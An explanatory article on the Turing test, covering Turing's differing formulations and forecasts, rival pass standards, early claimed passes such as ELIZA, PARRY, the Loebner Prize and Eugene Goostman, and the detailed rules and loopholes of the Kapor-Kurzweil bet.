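# The Turing test as an AI milestone: the long-standing bets, the recent experiments and whether the test has been passed

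## What did Turing propose, and what did he predict?

In the Turing test, a person tries to tell a machine from a human by text alone, while the machine tries to pass as human. The British mathematician and codebreaker Alan Turing proposed it in 1950 as the "imitation game". It has since become a milestone for artificial intelligence, and people have predicted when a machine will pass it and occasionally bet on the outcome. In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor and the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet $20,000 on whether a computer would pass by the end of 2029. In May 2026 Jones and Bergen reported in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* that three large language models (AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to produce language) had passed.

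Whether that settles anything depends on what counts as a pass, and Turing was vague about this. He described the game three times, with different rules each time, and made two forecasts about it, for dates half a century apart.

### The game of 1950

Turing's earliest version of the test, from 1948, was a chess match in which a player faces a chess program and a human opponent and tries to work out which is which. The better-known version comes from his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. Turing began with the question "Can machines think?" but almost at once replaced it with a game. He argued that if the question's meaning lay in how people commonly use the words, an opinion poll would answer it, which he called absurd.

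Turing first described the game without a machine. A man (A) and a woman (B) sit apart from a judge, whom Turing called the interrogator and who may be of either sex. The judge knows them only as X and Y and has to work out which is which by typing questions and reading typed answers, so that their voices don't identify them. The man tries to mislead the judge. Asked about the length of his hair, he might reply that it is shingled and that the longest strands are about nine inches. The woman tries to help the judge, probably by telling the truth. She can insist that she is the woman, but this doesn't help because the man can type the same thing.

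Turing then put a machine in the place of the man, player A. He asked what would happen, and whether the judge would "decide wrongly as often" as when a man and a woman play. He substituted these two questions for "Can machines think?"

On the standard reading of the passage, the machine imitates a human being of either sex, and the judge compares it with the other hidden player, a real person called the human foil. This is a three-party test, with a judge, a machine and a foil. A few scholars read the passage literally, with the machine pretending to be a woman. But a few pages later Turing gave the part of B to a man, which makes little sense if the judge is looking for a woman. The philosopher Jack Copeland, in an introduction to the paper in *The Essential Turing* (2004), concludes that Turing probably never meant the machine to impersonate a woman. Graham Oppy and David Dowe agree in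 the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*.

The judge may ask about almost any subject. Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge (answered with "Count me out on this one"), a chess problem, and the sum of 34957 and 70764. The answer to the sum, given after about 30 seconds, is 105621, which is 100 too low. To pass as human, a machine should do arithmetic slowly and sometimes get it wrong.

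Turing called success in the game a criterion for thinking but did not offer it as a definition. He allowed that a machine might think and still play badly because it thought in an unhuman way. Awkwardly for anyone who wants to run the test, he did not specify how long a game should last or how many games a machine should play before it is judged, as the philosopher Diane Proudfoot points out in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science.

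### The jury of 1952

Turing returned to the game in a BBC radio discussion, *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?*, recorded on 10 January 1952 and broadcast four days later. The other speakers were the mathematician Max Newman, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite. In this version, a jury replaced the single judge. Each juror would question one hidden player, sometimes a machine and sometimes a man, and the jury would repeat this "quite a number of times". The machine would pass if it fooled a "considerable proportion" of the jurors.

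Turing added that the jurors "should not be expert about machines", as quoted in Warwick and Shah's *The importance of a human viewpoint on computer natural language capabilities* (2016). Copeland thinks this was for fairness, because experts would put the computer at an unfair disadvantage. The jurors could ask anything. Turing allowed the machine "all sorts of tricks" to seem more human, according to *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, Proudfoot's IEEE Spectrum article on the broadcast.

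In a two-party test, the judge talks to one partner and says whether it is human or machine. Turing touched on this format in 1950, when he compared the game without player B to a viva voce, an oral examination used to find out whether a student understands something or has merely learned it by rote. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, concludes from the variety of formats that there is no single Turing test, but a family of Turing-like tests.

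The versions of the test are not equally hard. In a three-party test the judge knows that exactly one of the two players is a machine, so a judge who cannot tell them apart will be right half the time. A two-party test has no such baseline. Suppose that judges call a machine human in 50% of chats and call real people human in 80%. The machine's figure looks like chance, but the judges are clearly detecting some difference between machines and people. Turing saw a related danger, that jurors afraid of the embarrassment of being fooled might answer "machine" every time without proper thought. No machine could then pass, however good it was.

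Jones and Bergen expect the three-party test to be harder for a machine for two reasons. The judge can compare the machine's answers with a real person's, whereas a two-party judge has only a mental picture of how people talk. The judge also knows the proportion of machines among the players, and so won't make the mistake of calling everyone human. They add that doing well in a two-party test shows that a machine is easy to mistake for a human, while being picked half the time in a three-party test shows that it is indistinguishable from one. Warwick and Shah (2015), in *Can machines think?*, also call the three-party test stricter, based on earlier experiments.

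### Two forecasts

In an often-quoted sentence from his 1950 paper, Turing said he believed that in about fifty years it would be possible to program computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ to play the game so well that an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. He measured storage in binary digits, so 10⁹ is about 125 megabytes, some 6,000 times the capacity he gave for the Manchester computer. In the same passage he predicted that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted".

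Two years later he sounded much less hopeful. When Newman asked about a contest with "no questions barred", Turing said it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance, which means 2052 or later.

Turing may have changed his mind between 1950 and 1952, or he may have been describing two different feats. Copeland takes the second view in HuffPost's *Why Eugene Goostman Did Not Pass the Turing Test*, arguing that Turing was forecasting a partial success in short conversations in 1950 and an actual pass in 1952. The wording supports this reading well, since the 1950 sentence includes a time limit and a modest rate of deception, and the 1952 radio remark includes neither.

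Copeland's reading does not fit perfectly, however. The 1950 game was already open to almost any subject, so the words "no questions barred" do not by themselves describe a harder one. And a machine that misleads three judges in ten by the year 2000 would seem to stand *some* chance. Turing may simply have grown more cautious, and Oppy and Dowe do list the radio remark among his "more cautious predictions". Copeland's reading is more likely, because five minutes is so tight a limit. But it relies on a brief reply in a radio discussion, and Turing seems never to have compared the two forecasts.

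### Three standards for a pass

Researchers have since taken three different pass marks from these texts.

Kevin Warwick and Huma Shah, who ran a large set of three-party tests at the Royal Society in London in 2014, use the lowest fixed threshold. They hold that a machine passes if judges fail to make the right identification in more than 30% of five-minute games. The chatbot Eugene Goostman met this standard with 33%. The threshold is 100% minus the 70% in Turing's forecast, which contains the only numbers he ever attached to the game. The wording of the broadcast also supports a threshold below one half, since a "considerable proportion" of a jury need not be half.

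Turing's sentence is a forecast of how far programmers would have got by about 2000, not a statement of what counts as passing the test. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber makes this objection in *No, the Turing Test has not been passed* (2014), where he describes the feat in the forecast as much simpler than the test itself. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, in *The Turing Test Is Not A Gallup Poll*, calls the sentence a "throwaway remark". Oppy and Dowe treat the percentage and the time limit as adjustable parameters of the test, which Turing set to particular values for one prediction. Copeland also argues that since Turing did not expect a machine to pass before about 2050, he cannot have regarded the feat he forecast for 2000 as a pass. That argument is only as strong as its reading of the 1952 remark.

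The same objection applies to the five-minute limit, which also comes from Turing's prediction. Jones and Bergen say that Turing suggested five minutes as a length for the test. Proudfoot denies that he set any length, and his wording supports her.

The scoring is also ambiguous, because "right identification" could mean spotting the machine or labelling both players correctly. The judges at the Royal Society could mark each player as human, machine or "unsure", and Warwick and Shah counted a game as a success for the machine whenever the judge did not identify it as a machine. A 33% score reached this way differs from a win rate, which is the share of three-party games in which a judge who must choose picks the machine as the human.

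Shieber's own standard is that judges should do no better than chance at identifying the machine. In a three-party test this means a win rate of at least 50%, the same mark Jones and Bergen use. Turing never mentions 50%, but the idea of the game supports it, because a judge can only guess if the machine's conversation is as human as the human participant's. The 1950 paper comes close to saying this when Turing imagines one computer mimicking another machine in the game and observes that the judge "would be unable to distinguish them". Proudfoot reports that some writers want the machine to beat chance. Jones and Bergen also tested for that, though they knew of nobody who had required it.

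Copeland takes the pass mark from the man-woman game, so the machine passes if judges are wrong about it as often as they are about a man imitating a woman. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, including Proudfoot, follow Copeland in *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2026) and ran both games to measure that error rate. They reject the 50% and 70% marks because Turing never specified either for scoring. Their best evidence is his question about whether the judge will "decide wrongly as often", the only place in Turing's paper where he compares results. It is hard to see what "as often" refers to if the man-woman game plays no part in the scoring, though Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges considers that game a "red herring".

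So the man-woman standard is the most defensible reading of Turing, and the 30% standard the least. But the man-woman standard depends on how well men can pass for women, which Turing did not know and which may vary between groups of players. If men mislead the judges in only 10% of games, a machine needs only 10% to pass, which is laxer than Warwick and Shah's 30%. The chance standard does not vary in this way, which may be part of why experimenters like it.

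The same results can pass a machine under one standard and fail it under another. In a hypothetical example, a laboratory runs 200 three-party games of five minutes each, and the judges pick the machine as the human in 80 of them, or 40%. It then runs 200 games in which a man imitates a woman, and the judges get 50 wrong, or 25%. The machine passes under Warwick and Shah's rule because 40% is more than 30%. It also passes under Copeland's, because the judges were wrong more often about the machine than about the men. It fails the chance standard, because judges who were guessing would pick the machine 80 times or fewer in only about three of every thousand such experiments, so these judges could evidently distinguish it from the human to some extent.

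If the men were better actors and misled the judges in 108 of the 200 games (54%), the machine would fail by Copeland's rule as well, even though its own results were unchanged.

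## Why were earlier claims of a pass rejected?

Well before large language models, four programs achieved results that people could present as a pass: a simulated paranoid patient in 1972, a program that specialised in whimsical conversation in 1991, the chatbot Cleverbot in 2011 and a simulated teenager in 2014. None of them understood much of what people typed. They did well largely because the test conditions were easy, and most of their tricks originated with ELIZA, a program from the 1960s.

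### ELIZA and its users

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote the program ELIZA between 1964 and 1966. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes how the program scans each typed sentence for keywords, some of which outrank others. In "I know everybody laughed at me", the word "everybody" outranks "I", so ELIZA may ask who in particular the user is thinking of. Each keyword has templates that cut the sentence into pieces. For "It seems that you hate me", one template isolates "hate" by looking for "you", then any words, then "me". A second rule puts that piece into a stock phrase to produce "What makes you think I hate you". The same rules work for any other verb, whatever it means. If ELIZA finds no keyword, it prints a filler such as "Please go on" or returns to something the user typed earlier.

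ELIZA's best-known set of rules made it respond like a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly turns a patient's statements back into questions. Weizenbaum chose this role because a therapist can "assume the pose of knowing almost nothing of the real world". If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the therapist has a reason for asking.

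*ELIZA Reanimated* (2025) describes how a team recovered ELIZA's original code and ran it on a restored 1960s time-sharing system. The program reproduced the sample conversation from Weizenbaum's paper except in two places.

Weizenbaum reported that some people were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. Others wanted privacy so that they could confide in it, according to IEEE Spectrum. Researchers now use the term "ELIZA effect" for this tendency to credit a simple program with understanding. Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, argues that the effect is not a malfunction, because people constantly read meaning into what others say and fill in the gaps, and they do the same with a machine. Shrager also thinks that Weizenbaum meant ELIZA as a platform for studying this habit, not as a chatbot. The 1966 paper supports him. In it, Weizenbaum proposed experiments, which he never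 ran, in which people would believe that a human was typing the replies, and he asked how to make such a test "more nearly rigorous and airtight".

In a sardonic 1962 article, Weizenbaum suggested scoring the writer of an "intelligent" program by multiplying the percentage of observers fooled by the time they took to catch on. Turing's 1950 forecast combines the same two quantities, and people argued about both for the next fifty years.

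### PARRY and the first Loebner contest

The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby wrote PARRY, a program that played a paranoid patient. In 1972 Colby and colleagues gave psychiatrists transcripts of conversations with PARRY and with real patients, and the psychiatrists did no better than chance at picking out the program. But they could only read the transcripts, and because paranoid patients often ignore questions or change the subject, PARRY's failures looked like symptoms. Weizenbaum replied with a parody, a "model" of an autistic child that never answered and so needed only a typewriter and no computer.

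In *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, Shieber (1994) used the term "PARRY's finesse" for the trick of giving a program a persona that makes its bad answers seem in character. He had just seen a program win a prize this way.

Hugh Loebner, a New York manufacturer of theatre equipment, funded an annual Turing test contest, first held at Boston's Computer Museum on 8 November 1991. Shieber was one of the referees, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett chaired the organising committee, which included Weizenbaum. The committee believed that no program had any chance in an unrestricted test, so it limited each hidden player to a single topic and told the judges to avoid "trickery or guile". It recruited the ten judges through a newspaper job advertisement and chose people with no special knowledge of computers. Each judge ranked the players from least to most human and drew a line between the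 machines and the people. Equipment failures left only two human players against six programs, and press deadlines cut each chat from about fifteen minutes to about seven.

On average the judges ranked both humans above all six programs, but five of the ten took Joseph Weintraub's program for a human. Its topic was "whimsical conversation", so its nonsense fit the topic. Shieber thought Weintraub deserved to win for spotting this loophole. When he asked Weintraub how he would have unmasked his own program, Weintraub suggested typing gibberish and waiting for the program to repeat it, but the rules did not allow this. Three judges took a woman answering questions about Shakespeare for a computer, one of them because they thought no human would know so much about him.

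The judges' instructions were also flawed. The committee had told them to expect at least two humans, and exactly two were left, so a judge who followed the instructions could not call a human a machine without also calling a machine human. Shieber thought this might explain one or two of the errors. Robert Epstein, who organised the contest, answered that three of the five judges whom Weintraub's program misled had ranked it above at least one real person, so where they drew the line between human and machine did not fully explain their mistakes.

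Weintraub then advertised his program as the first to pass the Turing test. Dennett, on the committee's behalf, demanded that he stop and threatened a lawsuit, and Weintraub apparently complied.

### Shieber's objection and Loebner's reply

Shieber's main criticism was of the prize itself. A technology prize helps, he argued, when its purpose is clear and the goal lies just beyond what engineers can already do. The Kremer prize for human-powered flight, set up in 1959 and won in 1977, met both conditions. He imagined a yearly prize for human-powered flight in Leonardo da Vinci's time. Someone with springs on his shoes wins the first contest. Everybody builds bigger springs for the next one, and after 25 years the chairman announces that there has been little progress in flight. Epstein had said after the 1991 contest that little progress had been made since ELIZA. To Shieber, this showed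 only that the contest measured tricks like the springs instead of progress in AI.

Loebner replied that people had discussed Turing's test for decades without running it, and that his main purpose was to develop the test. He argued that programmers could plan ahead because somebody would win every year, and that weak early winners would encourage others to enter. He also defended the springs, saying that serious work on them might have taught people about stress and strain sooner. In a letter to Salon (2003), he told readers who doubted that the test measured intelligence that it was "one measure of intelligence".

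Shieber was right about the technology, since the language models that later did well in Turing tests did not come out of the contest. Loebner had a better case on the narrower point that somebody had to try the test, because philosophers writing about it would probably not have predicted the trouble with the Shakespeare expert.

The organisers fixed some of the early faults, such as the restriction on topics, which they dropped in 1995. Temtsin and colleagues note that time limits ranged from 5 to 25 minutes over the years. Judges had five minutes per player in 2003, at least twenty per pair from 2004 to 2007, only five for both players together in 2008 and 2009, and 25 from 2010. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) summarises the usual complaints, which are that the contest rewarded deception and ELIZA-style gimmicks and relied on untrained judges making quick decisions.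 The complaint about judges is unfair to the later contests, which gave judges more time and sometimes had professors of artificial intelligence on the panel.

There were three levels of award:

| Award | Prize money | Condition | Won? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bronze | Usually $2,000 to $5,000 | Most human-like program of the year | Every year |
| Silver | $25,000 | Fool half the judges in a text conversation | Never |
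| Gold | $100,000 | Also deal with sound and images | Never |

The silver condition, which forecasters later borrowed, appears in this form in the International Herald Tribune (2001). Temtsin and colleagues say that the gold medal required a robot body, but Loebner's account differs. In his email *Re: Turing Test question* (2001), he told Stevan Harnad that he had wanted to include robotics but could not persuade the committee. After its members resigned as a group, he added only the audio-visual requirement, and even that drew strong protest.

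Weintraub's program fooled half the judges in 1991, the share later required for the contest's silver medal, but only with conversation restricted to one topic. Elbot won in 2008 without that restriction, fooling three of twelve judges in five-minute conversations. By 2019, its last year, the contest was no longer a Turing test, because members of the public chatted with programs they knew were programs.

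### Eugene Goostman

The most famous claim of a pass came from outside the Loebner Prize. On 7 June 2014, the sixtieth anniversary of Turing's death, Warwick and Shah ran their tests at the Royal Society. The next day, the University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014) announced that a machine had passed for the first time. Thirty judges each played five three-party games of five minutes, one against each of five programs, for 300 conversations in all. Eugene Goostman misled ten of the thirty judges, or 33%, just enough to clear the organisers' 30% mark.

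The Goostman program played a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy. Vladimir Veselov, one of its creators, explained that a boy that age can claim to know anything but can't reasonably be expected to know everything. His nationality also excused his mistakes in English. When one judge asked about his weight, Goostman replied that his grandfather had taught him not to give out personal information. The judge, a robotics expert, still marked both Goostman and the real person as human, despite having been told that one of them was a machine.

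Murray Shanahan, an artificial intelligence researcher, called the announcement "a great shame" in Imperial College London's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test*. Like Shieber, he rejected the 30% standard, and he thought five minutes was too short. He also said that the designers had bent the rules with their choice of character, and that PARRY had already met the same criteria in 1972. Other critics tested the program themselves, including the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who asked it how many legs a camel has and got the answer "Something between 2 and 4. Maybe, three?"

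Warwick and Shah (2015), in *Passing the Turing Test Does Not Mean the End of Humanity*, answered that Turing's test was never a test of human-level intelligence, so Goostman's lack of it was no objection. They also pointed out that someone who goes online to chat with a known bot is not playing the game, because a judge has to find out what the other player is. They added that critics could overrate their own skill as judges. The philosopher Luciano Floridi and his colleagues had reported that they easily told the machines from the humans in nine games in 2008, but according to Warwick and Shah, the group got four of the nine wrong.

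These are fair points, and the one about known bots does weaken Aaronson's demonstration. But they don't justify the 30% standard, on which the claim depended. Even by that standard, the result was very narrow. If Goostman had fooled one fewer judge, it would have scored exactly 30% and missed the announced mark. At a similar event in 2012 it had scored 29%. A program that fools a quarter of judges on average would still fool ten or more out of thirty about one time in five, so some program was likely to pass eventually.

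### Faults to avoid next time

Warwick and Shah cited Turing for the five-minute limit, but they also acknowledged that the technology was not ready for longer tests and that a machine would find it extremely difficult to fool a judge for twenty minutes. The fact that a machine would probably fail a longer test is a poor reason to count success in a short one as a pass. In a three-party game the judge also has to split the five minutes between two players, and the robotics expert managed six questions to each.

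The scoring also allowed a machine to get credit for saying nothing. In one chat at the Royal Society, Cleverbot sent no messages, apparently because of a technical fault. The judge tried "silence is golden" and a few other remarks, then marked it "unsure", which under Warwick and Shah's rule counts in the machine's favour. They accepted that a machine could in theory pass by staying silent, or even by being switched off. Making the judge choose between the two players removes the "unsure" option, and a pass mark of 50% is much harder to reach through luck or a few judges' leniency.

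Personas are harder to regulate. Turing allowed the machine to use tricks, and human players have personalities too, so banning personas would make little sense. But a wrong answer hardly counts against a machine playing a paranoid patient or a boy writing in a foreign language. An adult persona fluent in the language of the test would give the judge more evidence.

Finally, a program's score is hard to interpret without the score of real people in the same test. At a festival in Guwahati, India, in 2011, a modified Cleverbot was rated 59.3% human from 1,334 votes. This is less impressive than it looks, because the real people were rated only 63.3% human. The Royal Society games also included humans, but in the announcement Goostman was compared with a fixed 30%, and the rate at which judges had recognised the humans was not reported. Some of those humans were also a poor basis for comparison.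 One claimed not to know their own name, and the judge took this person for a machine and the program JFred for a man.

Experimenters also need to include a machine that should fail, to check that the judges are paying attention. Jones and Bergen used ELIZA for this, and judges still picked it as the human 23% of the time. Many of those judges chose it because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI.

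## What exactly did Kapor and Kurzweil bet on?

Mitchell Kapor and Ray Kurzweil made their bet in 2002, after ten years of Loebner contests had shown how much better a weak program can seem in a short chat. They spent months negotiating rules that would be harder to exploit. Each judge gets two hours with each candidate, and the computer has to meet two separate scoring conditions. The rules also have gaps, some of which could determine who wins.

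### The stake and the deadline

The wager was the first on Long Bets, the Long Now Foundation's public register of long-term bets. Kapor and Kurzweil's *Bet 1* (2002) records Kapor's prediction that "by 2029 no computer - or 'machine intelligence' - will have passed the Turing Test", which Kurzweil challenges. The detailed terms give Kurzweil until the end of 2029, although "by 2029" could mean before the year starts.

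The $20,000 stake goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, if Kapor wins, and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does. Long Bets allows only even odds and outright wins, so each man put in about $10,000. Bettors donate their stakes at the start to the Long Now Foundation, which invests the money and keeps half of the growth. The other half goes to the winner's charity, which may therefore receive well over $20,000. A winner who has lost interest in his original charity may choose another.

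### Kapor's case

In *Why I Think I Will Win*, Kapor (2002) began with the breadth of the test. A judge may ask about anything in human experience, real or imagined, and may jump between subjects with odd analogies. Kapor thought a machine might get a perfect score on the SAT, the American college entrance exam, or win the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, because both depend on recalling facts. But he could not imagine one that matched everything people do with their imaginations.

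Kapor's main argument is that a computer cannot have the experiences people talk about with each other, because it has no body, senses or self-awareness, and none of the feelings that shape what people can think. He argues that a smart judge who is determined to expose the computer will ask about those experiences.

Kurzweil expected a machine to absorb much of its knowledge by reading. Kapor argued that people learn mainly by experience, and that most of what they know about physical and emotional life is tacit. They have never put this knowledge into words and often couldn't, so it isn't in books. He thought a machine that had read a whole library would be a kind of idiot savant, which a judge would easily recognise.

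Kapor also doubted that the brain is a computer in any useful sense. He argued that nobody knew whether running the right algorithms would be enough to reproduce human mental activity, and that the brain works closely with the hormonal system, which regulates emotion. Scientists have always borrowed metaphors from the technology of their day, he wrote, and he expected them to drop this one as they had dropped the comparison of the brain to a telephone switchboard. His other example was the heart as a pump, although that comparison turned out to be right. Finally, he pointed to the field's record. Programs that played checkers and proved geometry theorems in the 1950s led researchers to make promises they did not keep. In the 1980s investors put large sums into expert systems, which applied hand-written rules to a narrow subject, and the boom ended in a bust.

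The argument from tacit knowledge is the best of these, because it identifies where a machine that learned from text ought to fail. But the judge sees only text, so the machine only has to write what a person would write about cold water, even if it doesn't know what cold water feels like, and people have written a great deal about it. To complete the argument, Kapor needed to show that a judge can draw out things that people will readily type when asked but that hardly anyone has typed before. Such things may well exist, but his essay gives no example of a question that would expose the machine.

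### Kurzweil's case

Kurzweil split the problem into hardware and software. On hardware, he argued that the growth in computing power is older than the microchip and would outlast it. Engineers had moved from electromechanical calculators to relays, then to vacuum tubes, single transistors and integrated circuits, and each time one technology approached its limits they had found another. He estimated the brain's capacity by multiplying three numbers:

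10¹¹ neurons × 10³ connections per neuron × 200 operations per connection per second = 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second

He thought this a conservatively high figure, and he expected ordinary silicon chips to reach it before 2020.

Kurzweil admitted that the software would be harder to develop than the hardware. He proposed to reverse-engineer the brain by working out how each region processes information and then building something that works the same way. By his count, scientists already had detailed models of several dozen of the several hundred types of neuron and had reverse-engineered about two dozen of the several hundred brain regions. He expected that within 20 to 25 years they would be able to send scanners the size of blood cells through the brain's capillaries. He did not think they would need to trace every connection, because the wiring within a region follows patterns. He cited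 Lloyd Watts, who had modelled more than a dozen regions of the auditory system. A computer could reproduce what such a region does with about a thousandth of the computation that its neurons could theoretically perform.

Kurzweil used the size of the genome to argue that the task was manageable. He calculated that, without its repetitions, the genome contains about 23 million bytes of information, less than Microsoft Word. The brain's wiring contains about a million times more, so most of its complexity must come from growth and experience. Engineers would therefore have to build only the initial design and then educate the machine. Once it had basic language skills, it could read all of human literature and millions of websites, far faster than any person.

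A weakness of the genome argument is that a short design may still be very hard to find, and the size of the genome is no guide to how long the search will take. The argument from trends in scanning has a similar problem, since a sharper picture of the brain does not guarantee an understanding of it. Kurzweil's date depended on the assumption that understanding would grow roughly as fast as the data.

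He also wrote that if the judge is competent and the test properly designed, a machine can't pass through tricks and would need intelligence at a fully human level. He thought the machine had the harder task because it has to invent a past and keep it consistent, while a person can draw on a real one.

### Kurzweil's reply

The two men published their essays together, and Kurzweil (2002), in *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"*, answered Kapor point by point. He argued that machines would have bodies too, real or virtual. He agreed that emotion is the most complex thing people do, and said it would therefore be the main target of efforts to reverse-engineer the brain. The hormonal system, in his view, is orders of magnitude simpler than the nervous system and adds little. He argued that the Turing test measures performance, so a machine needs to behave like something that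 can reflect on itself, whether or not it feels anything. He accepted the criticism of expert systems but thought it irrelevant, because human intelligence consists mainly of recognising patterns and the machines he had in mind would not run on hand-written rules.

Kurzweil called the point about learning from experience Kapor's most compelling argument and largely conceded it. He answered that artificial intelligences with bodies would learn by dealing with people directly and by watching people interact over the web. He also conceded that a machine would need to *surpass* ordinary human intelligence to pass a valid test, because it has a different history from a human and must defend a false one. He wrote that he was betting on a machine doing this.

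Neither man foresaw the kind of machine that later did well in Turing tests. Large language models learned to converse mostly from text, which Kapor thought could not work. Kurzweil came closer because he expected a machine to read the web, but he expected engineers to reverse-engineer the brain first, which the makers of these models did not do.

### How a session works

*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules, which Kurzweil prepared in consultation with Kapor. A committee of three runs the test. Kurzweil and Kapor each take a seat or name someone to take it, and those two members choose the third. If they cannot agree, the Long Now Foundation appoints a person who can represent a "middle ground" position. If either bettor is unavailable, the foundation fills his seat with someone who shares the views in his essay.

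The committee writes the detailed procedures, and its main goal is to prevent cheating. Where the rules don't cover something, the committee is to follow Turing's 1950 paper. Kapor and Kurzweil did not mention the 1952 broadcast, which described a non-expert jury.

For each trial, the committee picks three judges and three human foils. The judges must not know the foils personally or by reputation. Judges, foils and committee members must all be human, which the bet defines as biological people as the term was understood in 2001, without genetic enhancement and without help from machine intelligence, whether inside the head (a neural implant) or outside it (a computer). The ban on outside help has become more important than the ban on implants. Judges may not ask a chatbot for good questions or run the answers through detection software, and foils may not use a chatbot to look things up.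 Read literally, the definition could exclude nearly everyone today, because computers have influenced their thinking, but a sensible committee would apply it only to the interviews. The machine may use any technology except biological neurons.

Each judge then interviews each of the four candidates (three foils and one computer) for two hours by text message. That makes eight hours per judge and 24 hours per trial. A session has at least three trials, so it takes at least 72 hours of interviews.

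The foils are told to respond in as human a way as possible, and the computer is meant to do the same. None of them has to tell the truth, and all may invent a life story. Otherwise, the machine would have to reveal itself as soon as a judge asked where it grew up. But this also makes contradictions less useful to the judges, since they could come from a foil who made up a past badly.

### The two conditions

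After the interviews, each judge labels every candidate as human or machine. Each judge also ranks the four from 1, the least human, to 4, the most human. To pass, the computer must meet both of these conditions:

- **Majority:** at least two of the three judges label it human.
- **Ranking:** its median rank is equal to or higher than the median rank of at least two of the three foils.

The ranking guards against lenient judges. If they labelled everybody human, any machine would meet the majority condition, but they would still have to rank somebody last. The majority condition guards against foils who do so badly that a machine can outrank them without seeming human to anyone.

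Suppose the judges give these ranks:

| Candidate | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Foil A | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Foil B | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Foil C | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

The computer's ranks are 2, 3 and 1, so its median, or middle value, is 2. Foil A has a higher median of 4. Foils B and C tie with the computer, and since ties count in its favour, it meets the ranking condition. If Judges 1 and 2 also labelled it human, it passes the trial, even though Judge 3 ranked it the least human of the four.

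To pass, a computer normally needs two judges to place it among their top two. Here only Judge 2 did, but the computer still passed because the judges all ranked Foil A highly and disagreed about everyone else.

With only three judges, luck matters a great deal. Suppose the judges cannot tell the computer from the foils at all, so that each judge's ranking is effectively random, and each judge labels only the lowest-ranked candidate a machine. The chance that at least two judges place the computer in their top two is exactly 1/2, and favorable ties like the one in the table add another 1/16. The majority condition doesn't lower this chance, because a computer that two judges ranked last would fail on ranking anyway. A perfect imitator therefore passes a trial with a probability of 9/16, or about 56%, and fails about 44% of the time. If suspicious judges label two or three candidates as machines,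 its chances are worse.

### What the rules leave open

Combining the results of a session's three or more trials could reduce the effect of luck, but Kapor and Kurzweil did not specify how to combine them. The computer might have to pass every trial, most of them, or just one. The next table shows its chance of passing a three-trial session under each of these rules, on the same assumptions as before. The right-hand column shows the chances for a flawed machine that each judge ranks last half the time, twice as often as a guessing judge would, and otherwise places at random.

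| Trials the computer must pass | Perfect imitator | Machine that each judge spots half the time |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 18% | 3% |
| At least two | 59% | 22% |
| At least one | 92% | 66% |

Kurzweil will probably lose the bet even with a perfect imitator if the committee demands three passes out of three, and will probably win with a clearly flawed machine if one pass is enough. Two out of three seems the natural choice, but Kapor's and Kurzweil's representatives would have opposite interests, so the third member might have to decide.

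Repeated sessions help Kurzweil further, because he needs a computer to pass only once before the deadline. The Long Now Foundation doesn't have to run more than two sessions before the final one in 2029, for a total of three. Under the two-out-of-three rule, a perfect imitator would have about a 93% chance of passing at least one of three sessions, and the flawed machine would have about a 52% chance.

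The rules for choosing the computer are also loose. Kurzweil, any other member of the committee or the Long Now Foundation may call a session, and whoever calls it selects or provides a single computer. It doesn't have to be the best one available, so in principle Kapor could call a session and enter ELIZA. An early failure would not end the bet, but it would use up one of the sessions that the foundation has to run. Kapor and Kurzweil did not settle who chooses the computer for the final session, although they plainly expected that session to take place.

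Under the rules, a committee member who calls a session before the final one must pay for it or raise the funds. The rules don't specify who pays for the final session, or for an earlier one called by the foundation. The most likely interpretation is that the foundation pays for both.

Kapor and Kurzweil also didn't specify how much the judges should know about computers, so the committee uses its best judgment. Kurzweil's argument assumes a competent judge. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Ray Kurzweil*, he asked for one who is fairly sophisticated about what computers can and can't do, and said even an average engineer might not be good enough. Turing's 1950 forecast, however, was about an average judge. A committee that followed the 1950 paper closely could choose ordinary people, which would make the test easier to pass than the one Kurzweil describes.

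The two men may change the general rules only by agreement and for one of four reasons: the rules contradict themselves, don't fit Turing's intent of detecting human-level intelligence, are unfair, or can't be carried out. If either man is unavailable, the power passes to the committee. Turing's intent and fairness are both open to interpretation. Kapor could argue, for example, that three judges are too few for a fair test, and on the figures above he would be right, but he would need Kurzweil's agreement to change the rules as long as Kurzweil is available.

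Long Bets' general rules offer a way around most of this. If both bettors are alive and agree on who won, no session has to take place. If they disagree, the Long Now Foundation decides. It would presumably start from the last sentence of the bet's own rules, under which Kapor wins unless a computer has passed the test as described. An impressive result in someone else's experiment does not meet that condition. If no session takes place by the end of 2029 and Kapor does not concede, he wins by default, so Kurzweil needs to make sure that one does.

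### Where the bet stands

The bet appears to still be open. Long Bets lists no outcome, and there is no public sign that anyone has called a session or that either man has conceded.

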